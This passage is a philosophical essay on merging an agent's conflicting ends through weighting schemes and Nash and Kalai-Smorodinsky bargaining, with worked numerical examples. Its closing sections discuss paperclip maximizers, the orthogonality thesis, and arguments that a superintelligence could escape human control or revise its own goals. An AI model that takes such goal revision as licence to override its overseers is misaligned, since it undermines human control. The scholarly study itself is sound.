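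Cycles expose the agent to a money pump. If it has X, it will pay a small fee to swap X for Z, another to swap Z for Y, and a third to swap Y for X. It ends up with X again but less money. Unlike an agent with a gap in its preferences, this one prefers every trade it makes.

The best defense of the menu rule is that an agent should treat trades it can foresee as one decision. Its menu then contains all three plans, with and without the fees. If the agent uses one scale for that whole menu, keeping X ranks above paying three fees to get it back, as long as money counts toward at least one of its ends. This works only if the agent knows what a trader will offer next. If it doesn't, it can still avoid the cycle by fixing its scales in advance, as the all-options rule does.

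The agent then has to know which options are possible. Karni and Weymark concede that adding one option can reverse the order of two others, and regard this as arguably an unsatisfactory feature of relative utilitarianism. Suppose another plan, possible but out of the agent's reach, scores 20 for A and 0 for B. P now gets 0.5 for A instead of 1, so its total falls to 0.7, below Q's unchanged total of 1.0. Any possible option that scores more than 12.5 for A has this effect. Two agents with the same ends and the same available options could therefore choose differently because one of them counts more options as possible.

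A defender can reply that the list should include everything logically possible, so that every agent uses the same one. This works for ends that have a best and a worst possible outcome, and Peitler and Schlag limit the theorem for infinitely many options to such ends. But if there is no limit to how many paperclips could exist, the end of making as many as possible has no best outcome to score as 1. Even when there is a limit, it may be so high that the end hardly matters in ordinary decisions. If A's best possible score were 1,000, P's 10 points would add only 0.01 to its total.

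MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord raise another problem with scaling over all conceivable options. On many moral views, an act's value depends on what else the person could have done, as with the last apple, so the act has no single score to put on the list. They prefer to average over the decisions the agent might face, which avoids the cycles but makes the scale depend on the agent's initial probabilities.

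### Options that nobody would choose

Consistency also seems to favor the range method over the variance method. When all four options are available, the variance method selects Q over P by 2.60 to 2.52. Removing S, which is worse than Q for B and no better for A, lowers the standard deviation from 5 to 4.71 for A and raises it from 3.84 to 4.32 for B. P then wins by 2.58 to 2.31. An agent using the variance method would therefore switch from Q to P on learning that S was unavailable, although it was never going to choose S. Removing S doesn't affect the range method, because S isn't the only best or only worst option for either end.

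But the range method depends on R, which is dominated too. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing in 1951 that scales from 0 to 1 can change when someone adds or deletes a dominated option. It presents a method similar to relative utilitarianism that sets the scales using only the undominated options. An agent that added up its ends on such scales would ignore both R and S, and P would tie with Q.

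A defender of the range method can say that R should count because B does worse under it than under P, and that S shouldn't because it leaves each end's best and worst outcomes unchanged. This is a good reason for anyone who already thinks that those outcomes should set an end's scale. Someone who prefers variance thinks that the outcomes in between matter too, and will deny that S is irrelevant. Peitler and Schlag's axiom about comparable options therefore comes close to assuming what the two sides disagree about.

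The axiom about redundant options is harder to reject, since a redundant option offers nothing the agent couldn't already get from a lottery. The axiom rules out the variance method when that method counts duplicates as separate options. But Peitler and Schlag show that replacing their stronger axiom with this one allows another rule. That rule scales each end's utility from 0 to 1 and adds 1. It then finds the lottery that maximizes the product of these numbers, and weights each end by its number at that lottery.

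In the four-option example, that lottery gives P a 3/4 chance and Q a 1/4 chance. A's utility is 0.75 and B's is 0.4, so their weights are 1.75 and 1.4. P still wins with 2.03, but R now beats Q by 1.75 to 1.4 instead of tying with it. This rule treats the ends symmetrically and satisfies the Pareto condition, so Dhillon and Mertens need two further axioms, monotonicity and continuity, to exclude rules like it.

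### Whether anonymity binds ends

If we drop anonymity, any positive weights on the 0-to-1 scales satisfy Peitler and Schlag's other axioms. An agent that gives B one and a half times A's weight chooses Q, by 1.5 to 1.3, and is as consistent as one that weights them equally. The axioms therefore single out one rule for rational agents only if breaking anonymity is irrational.

Karni and Weymark call impartiality "a moral imperative", and between people it probably is one, but nobody can be unfair to an end. The best defense of anonymity relies instead on the principle that treating two things differently requires a reason, so an agent with no reason to favor A or B should weight them equally. This has some force for an agent that knows nothing about its ends except the numbers in the table. But if it knows that A is the end of housing the town and B is the end of preserving the wetland, it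 may simply care more about the wetland.

Anonymity may not even forbid this. The axiom rules out weights that depend on whose ranking it is, but not weights that depend on what the ranking contains. Börgers and Choo give the example of a planner who thinks that anyone who ranks a particular option above another has bad taste, and so gives their preferences almost no weight. This is paternalistic, but it can still be anonymous, because anyone else with the same taste would get the same treatment. A person stays the same person when her preferences change, but little is left of the end of preserving the wetland once it ranks plans by how many houses they provide. An agent that gives extra weight to whichever end favors the wetland can therefore satisfy anonymity.

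In Börgers and Choo's proof, the axiom about redundant options excludes such policies. Together with their other conditions, it prevents a person's weight from varying with her preferences. This guards against paternalism when the rule combines different people's preferences, but when it combines one agent's ends, it would stop the agent from weighing them by what they are about. Expected utility theory allows an agent to prefer wetlands to houses or houses to wetlands, but it doesn't tell the agent to ignore the difference between them. So although a defender might say we should expect this restriction because structural rationality is indifferent to content, that indifference doesn't require it.

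Swapping the ends' rankings also presupposes that the rankings contain the same kind of information. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, apply the theory of merging people's preferences to dimensions of value. They point out that whatever scale suits one person's welfare plausibly suits everyone's, but different dimensions can need different scales. Perhaps we can say that one experience contains twice as much pleasure as another, but can only rank experiences of beauty. To combine the two, we would have to discard information about pleasure or invent some about beauty. Hedden and Nebel think that comparisons across such dimensions are still possible, but they suspect that no single method suits every case. The uniqueness theorems avoid the problem by assuming that every end comes with preferences among lotteries.

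### How many ends there are

Equal weights also depend on how the agent counts its ends. Suppose it wants the wetland for the sake of the birds and also for the sake of the plants, and the four options score the same on each of these ends as they do on B. If we count them as two ends, P totals 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 and Q totals 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.0, so the range method selects Q. If we count them as one, it selects P, by 1.2 to 1.0.

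The same thing happens when Peitler and Schlag apply the menu rule to one person's successive selves. Suppose she has a sum of money to spend over two weeks, values every dollar equally whenever she spends it, and none of her selves cares about the past. Later spending then counts more, because more of her selves care about it. If she has one self per week, a dollar spent in the second week counts twice as much as one spent in the first. If she has one self per day, a dollar spent on the last day counts fourteen times as much as one spent on the first. Peitler and Schlag note that the preference for later spending comes from their assumption about the past, and they leave open whether that assumption is plausible. Given the assumption, the size of the effect depends on how finely we divide her life into selves.

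One solution is to count each distinct ranking only once, giving the birds and the plants half a weight each. Börgers and Choo observe that Dhillon and Mertens's axioms would allow this kind of adjustment without continuity. The case for continuity is that without it a trivial change could have a large effect. If the end concerning plants ranked S very slightly higher, the two rankings would no longer be identical, both ends would get full weight, and the agent would switch from P to Q. The agent could avoid the jump by discounting similar ends gradually, but then the trade-off rate between A and the birds would depend on what the agent wants for the plants. That would violate Börgers and Choo's axiom that the rate between two members depends only on those two.

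Another solution is to merge in stages, first the birds with the plants, and then the result with the town. In *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) call for such merging to meet a consistency condition. If two separate groups each rank one option at least as high as another, the combined group must do so too, and strictly higher if either group does. They prove that, if the rankings agree on at least one comparison and are varied enough, each member must have the same weight in every group. The range method fails this condition if the agent rescales at each stage. Merging the birds with the plants, rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1, and then adding the town gives P, while merging all three at once gives Q. Fixed weights remove the inconsistency, but three equal weights and weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2 both meet the condition.

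The most principled way to count an agent's ends is to include only what it wants for its own sake. If it cares about the birds and the plants for their own sake, and about the wetland only because they live there, then the birds and the plants are its two final ends here. Sometimes this will settle the count. But someone who loves a marsh may be unable to say whether she loves one thing or several, and there may be no fact about which it is.

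## Settling the conflict as a bargain between ends

An agent can't add up its ends without a common unit, and the axioms for choosing one allow more than one scale. Bargaining theory offers a way to settle the conflict without a common unit. A buyer and a seller can agree on the price of a house even if nobody knows whether a thousand dollars matters more to one than to the other. An agent could likewise imagine a representative for each of its ends and ask what the representatives would agree to.

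Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend this approach for people torn between moral theories. In one of their cases, Jane is giving away her savings and is equally confident in two theories. Under one, she should fund a fertility program, which would lead to two more births, and under the other, she should fund contraception, which would lead to two fewer. If she gives half to each, the effects cancel out. Buying malaria nets is better than achieving nothing under both theories, so if a representative of each theory could make a deal, they would choose the nets. They wouldn't need to know how the value of a birth under one theory compares with its value under the other.

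### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people would agree to if they were highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. The answer depends on the disagreement point, which is what each of them gets if they fail to agree. Suppose for now that failing to agree would leave both ends with a score of 0. Nash's four axioms, restated for ends, are:

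- Efficiency: no available option or lottery is better for both ends than the solution.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of an end's scores doesn't change the solution.
- Symmetry: if the ends are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- Contraction consistency: if some options become unavailable, but the solution and the disagreement point stay the same as options, the solution doesn't change.

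Bargaining theorists usually call the last axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Nash's axiom concerns changes in what is available, whereas Arrow's condition of the same name concerns changes in the rankings.

Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. For each option or lottery, it subtracts each end's disagreement score from that end's score, then chooses the option or lottery with the largest product of the two gains. In the four-option example, a lottery that gives P with probability *p* and Q otherwise has an expected score of 10*p* for A and 10 − 8*p* for B. The product is 100*p* − 80*p*², which is largest when *p* is 0.625. The agent should therefore give P a 62.5 percent chance, which yields an expected score of 6.25 for A and 5 for B.

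Multiplying B's scores by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the same lottery still has the largest product. At that lottery, a slight increase in the chance of P raises A's score by the same percentage as it lowers B's, and percentages don't depend on units. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can trade nine goods, and the trade with the largest product gains Bill 12 points and Jack 5. If we multiply Jack's numbers by ten, that trade still has the largest product, but maximizing the sum would now give Jack everything except possibly a pen.

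We can apply Nash's proof to the four-option example. We first divide A's scores by 6.25 and B's by 5, so that the winning lottery scores 1 for each end. P now scores 1.6 and 0.4, and Q scores 0 and 2. Each totals 2, and no available option totals more. We then consider a larger set, containing every pair of scores that are at least 0 and total at most 2. The ends are interchangeable in this set, so by symmetry they gain equally, and by efficiency they get 1 each. The larger set contains all the agent's actual options, which include the lottery that scores 1 for each end. By contraction consistency, that lottery is also the solution for the actual options, and by scale invariance it is still the solution on the original scores.

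The same steps work for other sets of options. After the rescaling, no option can total more than 2. If one did, mixing a small chance of it with the winning lottery would give a product above 1.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) prove that a different set of four axioms also has a unique solution. They keep efficiency, scale invariance and symmetry but replace contraction consistency with monotonicity. Suppose new options leave B's best possible score unchanged and never reduce the most A can get at any given score for B. Monotonicity requires that A not end up with less than before.

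Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the agent discovers a plan that scores 6 for A and 8 for B. The product of these scores, 48, is larger than that of any lottery, so Nash's rule selects the plan with certainty. A's score then falls from 6.25 to 6, even though the new plan only expanded the range of scores available for A.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution takes the best score each end could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point, and moves both ends the same fraction of the way from disagreement to those scores. From (0, 0), each end's best score is 10, so the solution sets 10*p* equal to 10 − 8*p*. That gives P a 55.6 percent chance and each end a score of about 5.6. With the new plan available, the solution becomes a lottery with an 80 percent chance of that plan and a 20 percent chance of P, and both scores rise to 6.8.

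This rule violates contraction consistency instead. If the agent could never give Q more than an 80 percent chance, B's best score would fall from 10 to 8.4. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would then give P a 61 percent chance, even though the old lottery would still be available. Nash's solution would stay at 62.5 percent. As *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains, no rule that keeps the other standard axioms can satisfy both.

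Neither violation seems to be a failure of rationality. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested that a bargainer's best possible outcome may affect what she can aspire to, which would explain why losing it matters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, think this suggestion has about as much merit when the bargainers are moral theories as when they are people. Both rules also treat the ends symmetrically, so symmetry gives no reason to prefer either rule.

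Some bargaining rules do need a common unit. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) contrasts the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules with rules that compare utilities between parties, such as the egalitarian rule, which equalizes gains. In this example the egalitarian rule happens to agree with Kalai-Smorodinsky, but it would select P with certainty if we multiplied B's scores by 100.

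### What disagreement means within one agent

An agent can bargain between its ends without a common unit, but it needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if no deal is reached. If a house sale falls through, for example, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who apply Nash's rule to moral theories, point out that bargaining within one person is only a metaphor. There is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so someone has to choose a disagreement point that makes the rule work well.

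They consider several candidates. Disagreement could give each theory its worst available score, or its worst score among the undominated options. It could mean picking a theory at random and following it, or it could be an independent default, such as doing nothing. For the four-option example, these ideas give different lotteries:

| If the ends fail to agree | A's score | B's score | Chance of P (Nash) | Chance of P (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
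|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets its worst score of all | 0 | 0 | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| Each gets its worst undominated score | 0 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| The agent tosses a coin between P and Q | 5 | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| The agent tosses a coin between R and Q | 5 | 5 | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| The agent carries out R | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

P and R tie for the top score on A, so both coin tosses are between the ends' favorites. If we break the tie in favor of P, no lottery is better than the toss for both ends, so there is nothing left to bargain over. If we break it in favor of R, the toss gives B a lower score than it could have had at no loss to A, and the ends can bargain over what they would gain by avoiding the toss.

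The first row depends on R, which no agent with these ends would choose. Without R, B's worst score is 2 and the chance of P under Nash's rule falls from 62.5 to 50 percent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, who is choosing among grant applications when he receives a new one proposing to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. It is no better than any of the others on either theory he takes seriously, and much worse on one, so it shouldn't affect his choice among the others. They take this as a reason to set the disagreement point using only undominated options.

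Even then, the disagreement point can affect the result for reasons that have little to do with how good the options are. Suppose failing to agree would mean a long delay, leaving A at −10 and B at 2. Nash's rule then selects Q for certain, because A would lose so much from a stalemate that its representative will accept a score of 0. Between people, this reflects a real difference in bargaining power, but it is odd for a single mind to give the town's housing less weight because indecision would be especially bad for the housing. If anything, that seems to be a reason to pay it more attention.

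### Weights in the exponents

Someone who is 75 percent confident in one moral theory and 25 percent confident in another presumably shouldn't weight them equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore raise each theory's gain to a power equal to the person's confidence in it before multiplying the gains together. With exponents of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and disagreement at (0, 0), Nash's rule gives P a 93.75 percent chance. More generally, P's chance is 1.25 times A's exponent when that exponent is at most 0.8, and P is certain when it is higher.

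The problem of choosing weights therefore returns. Anbarci and Sun report that Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten characterized these weighted solutions in 1972, and that Kalai later gave a simpler derivation from Nash's axioms without symmetry. So the symmetry axiom makes the exponents equal. Nash took it to express equal bargaining skill, but ends have no bargaining skill, and an agent that cares more about one of its ends has a reason to treat them differently.

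Exponents help with the problem of counting ends. If the agent divides the end of preserving the wetland into one for the birds and one for the plants, it can divide the exponent between them too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the product then stays the same, because multiplying two powers of a number adds their exponents. If all three ends had equal exponents instead, P's chance would fall from 62.5 to 41.7 percent. The agent still has to decide whether the birds and the plants should share one exponent or have a full one each.

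### Whether rational bargainers must reach one agreement

Another way to defend a unique solution is to describe how bargaining proceeds and show that rational bargainers would arrive at a single agreement. According to *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*, Harsanyi did this in 1956 with a model that the economist Frederik Zeuthen had published in 1930. In the model, each side makes an offer and works out the largest risk of no deal it would run by holding out for its own offer instead of accepting the other side's. The side willing to run the smaller risk concedes next.

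Suppose A's representative offers P and B's offers Q, with disagreement at (0, 0). In each round, the representative willing to run the smaller risk of disagreement concedes. Q gives A nothing, so A's representative would run any risk short of certain disagreement rather than accept it. P gives B 2 points and Q gives it 10, so B's representative would risk at most 80 percent and has to concede, perhaps by offering a lottery with a 30 percent chance of P and a 70 percent chance of Q. A's representative would now risk up to 70 percent and B's about 74 percent, so A's has to concede. In each round, the conceding representative is the one whose offer gives the smaller product of A's and B's points, so the offers move toward Nash's solution, a lottery with a 62.5 percent chance of P.

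Harsanyi thought that equally rational bargainers would follow the same rule for making concessions. The economist Thomas Schelling disagreed in "For the Abandonment of Symmetry in Game Theory", an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980). He thought that rational bargainers settle on whatever outcome they both expect, and that a precedent or a conspicuous landmark can lead them to an unequal split. If both expect A's side to get its way, B's side makes no mistake by conceding. In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless published a theory that selects a single outcome for every game.

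The philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, reached a different solution. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), each bargainer first claims the most she could get and then makes concessions. Gauthier measured each concession as a fraction of the gain the bargainer had claimed, and argued that rational bargainers would minimize the largest concession. Starting from (0, 0), A concedes 1 − *p* and B concedes 0.8*p*. The larger concession is smallest when the two are equal, which gives P a 55.6 percent chance, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does. Gauthier later gave up his own solution in favor of Nash's.

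In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed bargaining as a game in which two sides take turns making offers. Rejecting an offer delays the deal, which makes it worth less. If both sides correctly anticipate how the other would respond at every later stage, they can reach only one agreement, and they reach it immediately. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 percent for both sides. If A's side makes the first offer, it proposes a 65.8 percent chance of P. If B's side goes first, it proposes 59.2 percent. Each proposal gives the other side exactly what it could get by waiting. As the delay between offers gets shorter, both proposals approach 62.5 percent.

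That result depends on both sides being equally patient. If a deal loses value three times as fast for B's side as for A's, the chance of P approaches 93.75 percent, the same as with exponents of 0.75 and 0.25. In a variant of the game, rejecting an offer risks a breakdown in talks, and the solution depends on how likely each side thinks a breakdown is.

Neither version gives an agent a clear reason to weigh its ends in a particular way. The ends don't negotiate, so they can't be impatient for a deal or afraid that talks will fail. An end may give more weight to the near future, as the end of playing did in Pitis's example, but that concerns when the end is satisfied, and it isn't obvious that it should also reduce the end's influence over what the agent does now.

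Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent is dividing 100 hectares between the town and the wetland, and both ends get nothing if there is no agreement. If each end's score is its number of hectares, Nash's rule gives them 50 each. If the wetland's score is instead the square root of its hectares, which represents caution about gambling with it, the town gets about 67 and the wetland only 33. A cautious negotiator may well have to settle for less because she is more afraid of losing the deal, but someone who thinks the wetland is too precious to gamble with would hardly conclude that she should save less of it.

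### A lottery that no fixed ranking singles out

Bargaining also conflicts with the idea that the merged goal is a single ranking. A weighted sum puts a mixture of P and Q at the top only when A's weight is exactly 4/9, and every other mixture then ties with it, so the ranking gives the agent no reason to choose a 62.5 percent chance of P over a 10 percent chance. Peitler and Schlag prove that no method of merging rankings that obeys the axioms of expected utility can always put exactly the Nash solution at the top. They prove the same for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

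The weight at which the Nash solution ties for best also depends on the options. If P scored 3 for B instead of 2, Nash's rule would give P a 71.4 percent chance, and the tie would require a weight of 7/17, or about 0.41. An agent that bargains over each decision therefore has no fixed trade-off rate between its ends.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the violation of independence as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to expected utility must violate one of its axioms. They are more troubled by what the rule recommends. James wants to split a donation between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare because he is unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose that each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its cause receives, and that the disagreement point gives each theory its worst score. Nash's rule then recommends dividing the money according to his confidence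 in the theories, but it rates a weighted lottery for the whole donation just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

The rule also depends on which choices the agent considers together. They imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a fixed sum either to preventing human extinction or to helping homeless people. She is equally confident in two theories:

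| Jenny's choices | Score on the first theory | Score on the second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over both choices at once, with the disagreement point set at the worst undominated scores, she lets two die and gives to preventing extinction, which scores 9 on each theory. If she bargains over each choice separately, under Nash's rule she tosses a fair coin both times. All four combinations are then equally likely, and her expected score is 0 on each theory, so the joint bargain is much better on both. A weighted sum with fixed weights doesn't have this problem when the value of one choice is independent of the other.

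An agent could avoid the problem by bargaining once over everything it will ever do. Any efficient bargain maximizes some weighted sum, so the agent could adopt suitable weights and keep them. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it completely impractical to model every decision as part of one choice, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Even a lifelong bargain would need a disagreement point and exponents.

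They tentatively conclude that bargaining handles moral uncertainty worse than at least one version of the weighted sum, but they compare only Nash's solution. They think the best case for resisting their conclusion concerns fanaticism, in which a theory the person considers very unlikely determines what she does because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Kaczmarek and colleagues say their own bargaining approach eliminates this problem. Nash's rule is less prone to fanaticism than a weighted sum, but not immune. If failing to agree left A at −1,000 and B at 2, the rule would select Q for certain even if B's exponent were only 0.01.

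### What people consider a good compromise

Many people seem to find bargaining solutions attractive. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked adults in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three equally large groups. The proposals would shorten waiting times or journeys, lengthen lives, or lower the cost of a medical visit. In one scenario, one proposal would save the groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, while another would save each group $51. The first saves more in total, $203 against $153, but multiplying the three groups' savings together gives a product about 13 times as large for the second.

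In their main test, Moore and colleagues used outcomes of 1, 51 or 101. They chose 18 scenarios in which the sum and the product favored different proposals, and presented each in four contexts to three participants, which gave 216 responses. They repeated this with different visual aids. One chart showed the sum as an area, and another showed the product as a volume.

| Proposal chosen | Without charts | With one or both charts |
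|---|---|---|
| Largest product | 116 of 216 | 145 to 165 of 216 |
| Largest sum | 37 of 216 | 24 to 38 of 216 |

Participants favored the product even when they saw only the chart designed to represent the sum. They also preferred it to a rule that maximizes the worst-off group's outcome, and to sums with a penalty for inequality. The responses without charts are weaker evidence, because many participants seem to have struggled with the numbers. When one proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product, participants chose it in only 56 of 132 responses without charts, compared with 85 to 100 of 132 with charts.

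The two rules often agree. They favored different proposals in 0.8 percent of the scenarios built from outcomes of 1, 51 and 101, and in about 17 percent of those whose outcomes were drawn at random from 1 to 101. An agent could therefore make many decisions without choosing between the rules.

The experiment can't show which rule rationality requires, because a preference can be widespread without being rationally required. Participants were asked for a compromise, which may have steered them toward equal outcomes. They were also judging what to do for groups of people, where fairness matters. Moore and colleagues observe that the same formulas apply to conflicts within one person, such as wanting a burger while worrying about animal welfare, but that the assumptions behind the formulas may not carry over.

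The scenarios also gave all three groups' outcomes in the same unit, such as dollars or days, with a natural zero, whereas an agent with conflicting ends has neither a common unit nor a natural zero. And because no proposal involved any risk, participants who chose the proposal with the highest product were choosing a more even distribution. In the four-option example, however, neither P nor Q is an even compromise, and Nash's rule recommends a lottery that will leave one of the ends with its worst score among the undominated options.

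## Whether impartiality brings in the ends of other agents

Even if rationality required one particular symmetrical rule for merging an agent's ends, agents with different ends would still have different merged goals. Suppose one agent has only end A and another has only end B. Neither can break the rule, because neither has anything to merge. The first chooses P or R, and the second chooses Q. An agent with two ends, making paperclips and counting grains of sand, can follow the rule by weighting them equally, and its merged goal will still be about paperclips and sand.

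Impartiality among agents requires more, because each agent must then count the others' ends along with its own. If the two agents did this and used the range method, both would choose P. In terms associated with Thomas Nagel, "promote your own ends" is an agent-relative principle, because it gives each agent a different aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* contrasts such principles with agent-neutral ones, like the utilitarian principle that everyone ought to promote welfare, no matter whose it is. An agent can follow either kind of principle and still satisfy anonymity among its ends.

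Only impartiality among agents would push different agents toward a shared goal. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence may come to it simply by looking for coherence. (He is not the Sami Petersen who wrote about money pumps.)

### From coherence to ethics

Petersen begins with goals that are too complex to program directly, and counts even "maximize paperclips" among them. A programmer would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometers long, or clips in a computer simulation. The programmer would also have to decide whether a paperclip must have some chance of clipping paper. If so, a machine that turned all the paper and people into "paperclips" would fail at its own goal. Nobody could answer all these questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its goal.

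Learning a final end raises a puzzle that Petersen traces to Hume. If the machine revises its goal because the goal falls short of some standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen proposes overall coherence as the standard, since he thinks coherence can guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal. The machine makes its vague end more specific, as an agent might work out what preserving a wetland means, by looking for the version that best fits everything else it believes and wants.

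This coherence has to extend over time. Petersen illustrates this with Hortense, Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Street describes her as "a person at war with herself". Petersen concludes that a coherent plan requires some cooperation with one's future selves. He adds that Bostrom should agree, because Bostrom thinks almost any agent has a reason to keep its goals stable.

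For software, the distinction between a future self and another agent is unclear. A program can copy itself or swap memories with other programs, so there may be no fact about whether the machine that carries out a plan is the one that made it. Petersen therefore extends coherence from future selves to all "successors", including descendants that inherit the goal. He then extends it to predecessors, since the machine directs its successors toward its own goal and can see that its predecessors, including its human designers, directed it toward theirs. The designers presumably wanted paperclips for holding paper together, so in his account the machine settles on making useful ones.

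Even if the machine's designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on the boss of an office supply store, her goals have predecessors too. Petersen thinks the machine will find no sharp line between her goals and those of other humans, and will end up looking for coherence among the goals of all creatures, which he says "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30 percent, because his argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. For example, six independent claims that are each 82 percent likely have about a 30 percent chance of all being true. His argument also doesn't cover goals simple enough to specify in advance, such as maximizing the number of objects with one exact alloy, shape and size, though he is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a goal. Dung points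 out that developers can already train large models to pursue something as simple as a video game score, but he leaves open whether such training could produce a superintelligence's wide range of abilities.

### Later selves and other people

The step from future selves to other agents has an older history. Nagel argued that a prudent person regards the present as one time among others that are equally real, and that she should likewise regard herself as one person among equally real others. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, asks how an egoist could criticize Proximus, an imaginary man who postpones pains even when this makes them much worse. The best objection is that a pain hurts just as much if it comes later. But egoists can't use this objection, because they disregard other people's pains even though those hurt just as much.

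The comparison can also lead away from impartiality. In Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) shows that arguments against morality can support the present-aim theory, on which a person's reasons depend on what she wants now. *Incompletely relative rationality* (2005) explains the parallel by observing that the question in practical reasoning, "how should I now act?", refers to a time as well as a person. If an egoist may ignore other people because they are not him, perhaps Proximus may neglect his future self because it is not him now.

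Parfit also gives an example in which timing does seem to matter. A patient wakes up in a hospital and can't remember whether he had ten hours of agonizing surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his position would hope that they had already had the ten hours, and most would not consider this hope irrational. This makes it harder for an egoist to insist that reason requires people to ignore when a pain occurs.

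So an egoist who wants to treat people and times alike could become impartial, but could also care only about the present. It also isn't clear that he must treat them alike. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, doesn't find egoism plausible but doubts that egoists owe a special argument for treating them differently. Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he would not give to the smell of eucalyptus, and he doesn't argue for that difference either. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental". According to *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014), he thought that utilitarianism and rational egoism were each coherent, and that the contradiction lay in practical reason as a whole, which had no higher principle to choose between them.

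A common objection to this approach is that when I make a sacrifice for my future self, I get the benefit later, but when I make one for someone else, I don't. Petersen replies that this assumes a clear fact about which later person is me. There may be no such fact for software that has made several copies of itself. The reply weakens the objection for some machines, but it doesn't show that they must care about agents with different goals.

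### Korsgaard and the coherent eccentrics

Christine Korsgaard tries to reach impartiality without the comparison with time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) illustrates her view with Camille, who values herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover. These roles guide her choices, but only if she endorses them on reflection. Korsgaard argues that Camille confers value on her ends by choosing them, so she must value the rational capacity that lets her choose. Korsgaard calls this capacity humanity and thinks Camille must also value it in other people to be coherent. A Mafioso can't justify his conduct by principles that apply to everyone, so on this view he fails as a rational agent.

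Critics reply that something can be a condition of value without being valuable itself. A paperclip maximizer could regard its own reasoning merely as a means to more paperclips, and other agents' reasoning as either a means or an obstacle. Korsgaard answers that some principles are part of what it is to be an agent, just as providing shelter is part of what it is to be a house. But even if the maximizer is not fully an agent in her sense, it could still predict and plan extremely well, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

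Coherent villains are another problem for Korsgaard. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's reply to her, *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), for the suggestion that a Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering could be thoroughly coherent. Street discusses this Caligula along with harmless eccentrics, such as someone devoted to counting blades of grass. Kenneth Walden describes this as a dispute between Kantians like Korsgaard, who think that using practical reason at all commits everyone to certain duties, and Humeans like Street, who think it commits people to very little. If Caligula also wanted glory, he could combine his two ends using any of the rules for weighting or bargaining and remain just as cruel.

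Street also uses these characters to argue that if moral truth is independent of what anyone values, we are probably as bad at recognizing it as they are. *Moral lottery* (2011), a post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, objects that this treats every possible moral system as roughly equally likely, like tickets in a lottery, without giving a reason. This is a good reply to the skeptical argument, but it doesn't show that Caligula is incoherent. At most, it leaves room to say that he is wrong about what matters, which is a failure of substantive rationality.

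Petersen accepts that one of Street's imagined eccentrics is coherent: a person with a strange evolutionary history who still feels pain on Tuesdays but is as calm about it as the Buddha. Chappell pointed out in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this person could tell it was Tuesday from his own calm. Unlike Hortense, he has no conflict with his future self, because on Tuesday he won't mind the operation he has planned. So Hortense is incoherent because she plans something she will later try to prevent, not merely because she treats Tuesdays differently.

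### Being able to reconsider a goal

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) rely on a broad notion of intelligence rather than on coherence. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to given goals. But they think that an AI could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, and that a generally intelligent agent could also reflect on its goals and revise them. People often do this when two goals conflict and they have to decide which matters more. A conflict between ends could therefore lead an agent to ask whether either is worth pursuing.

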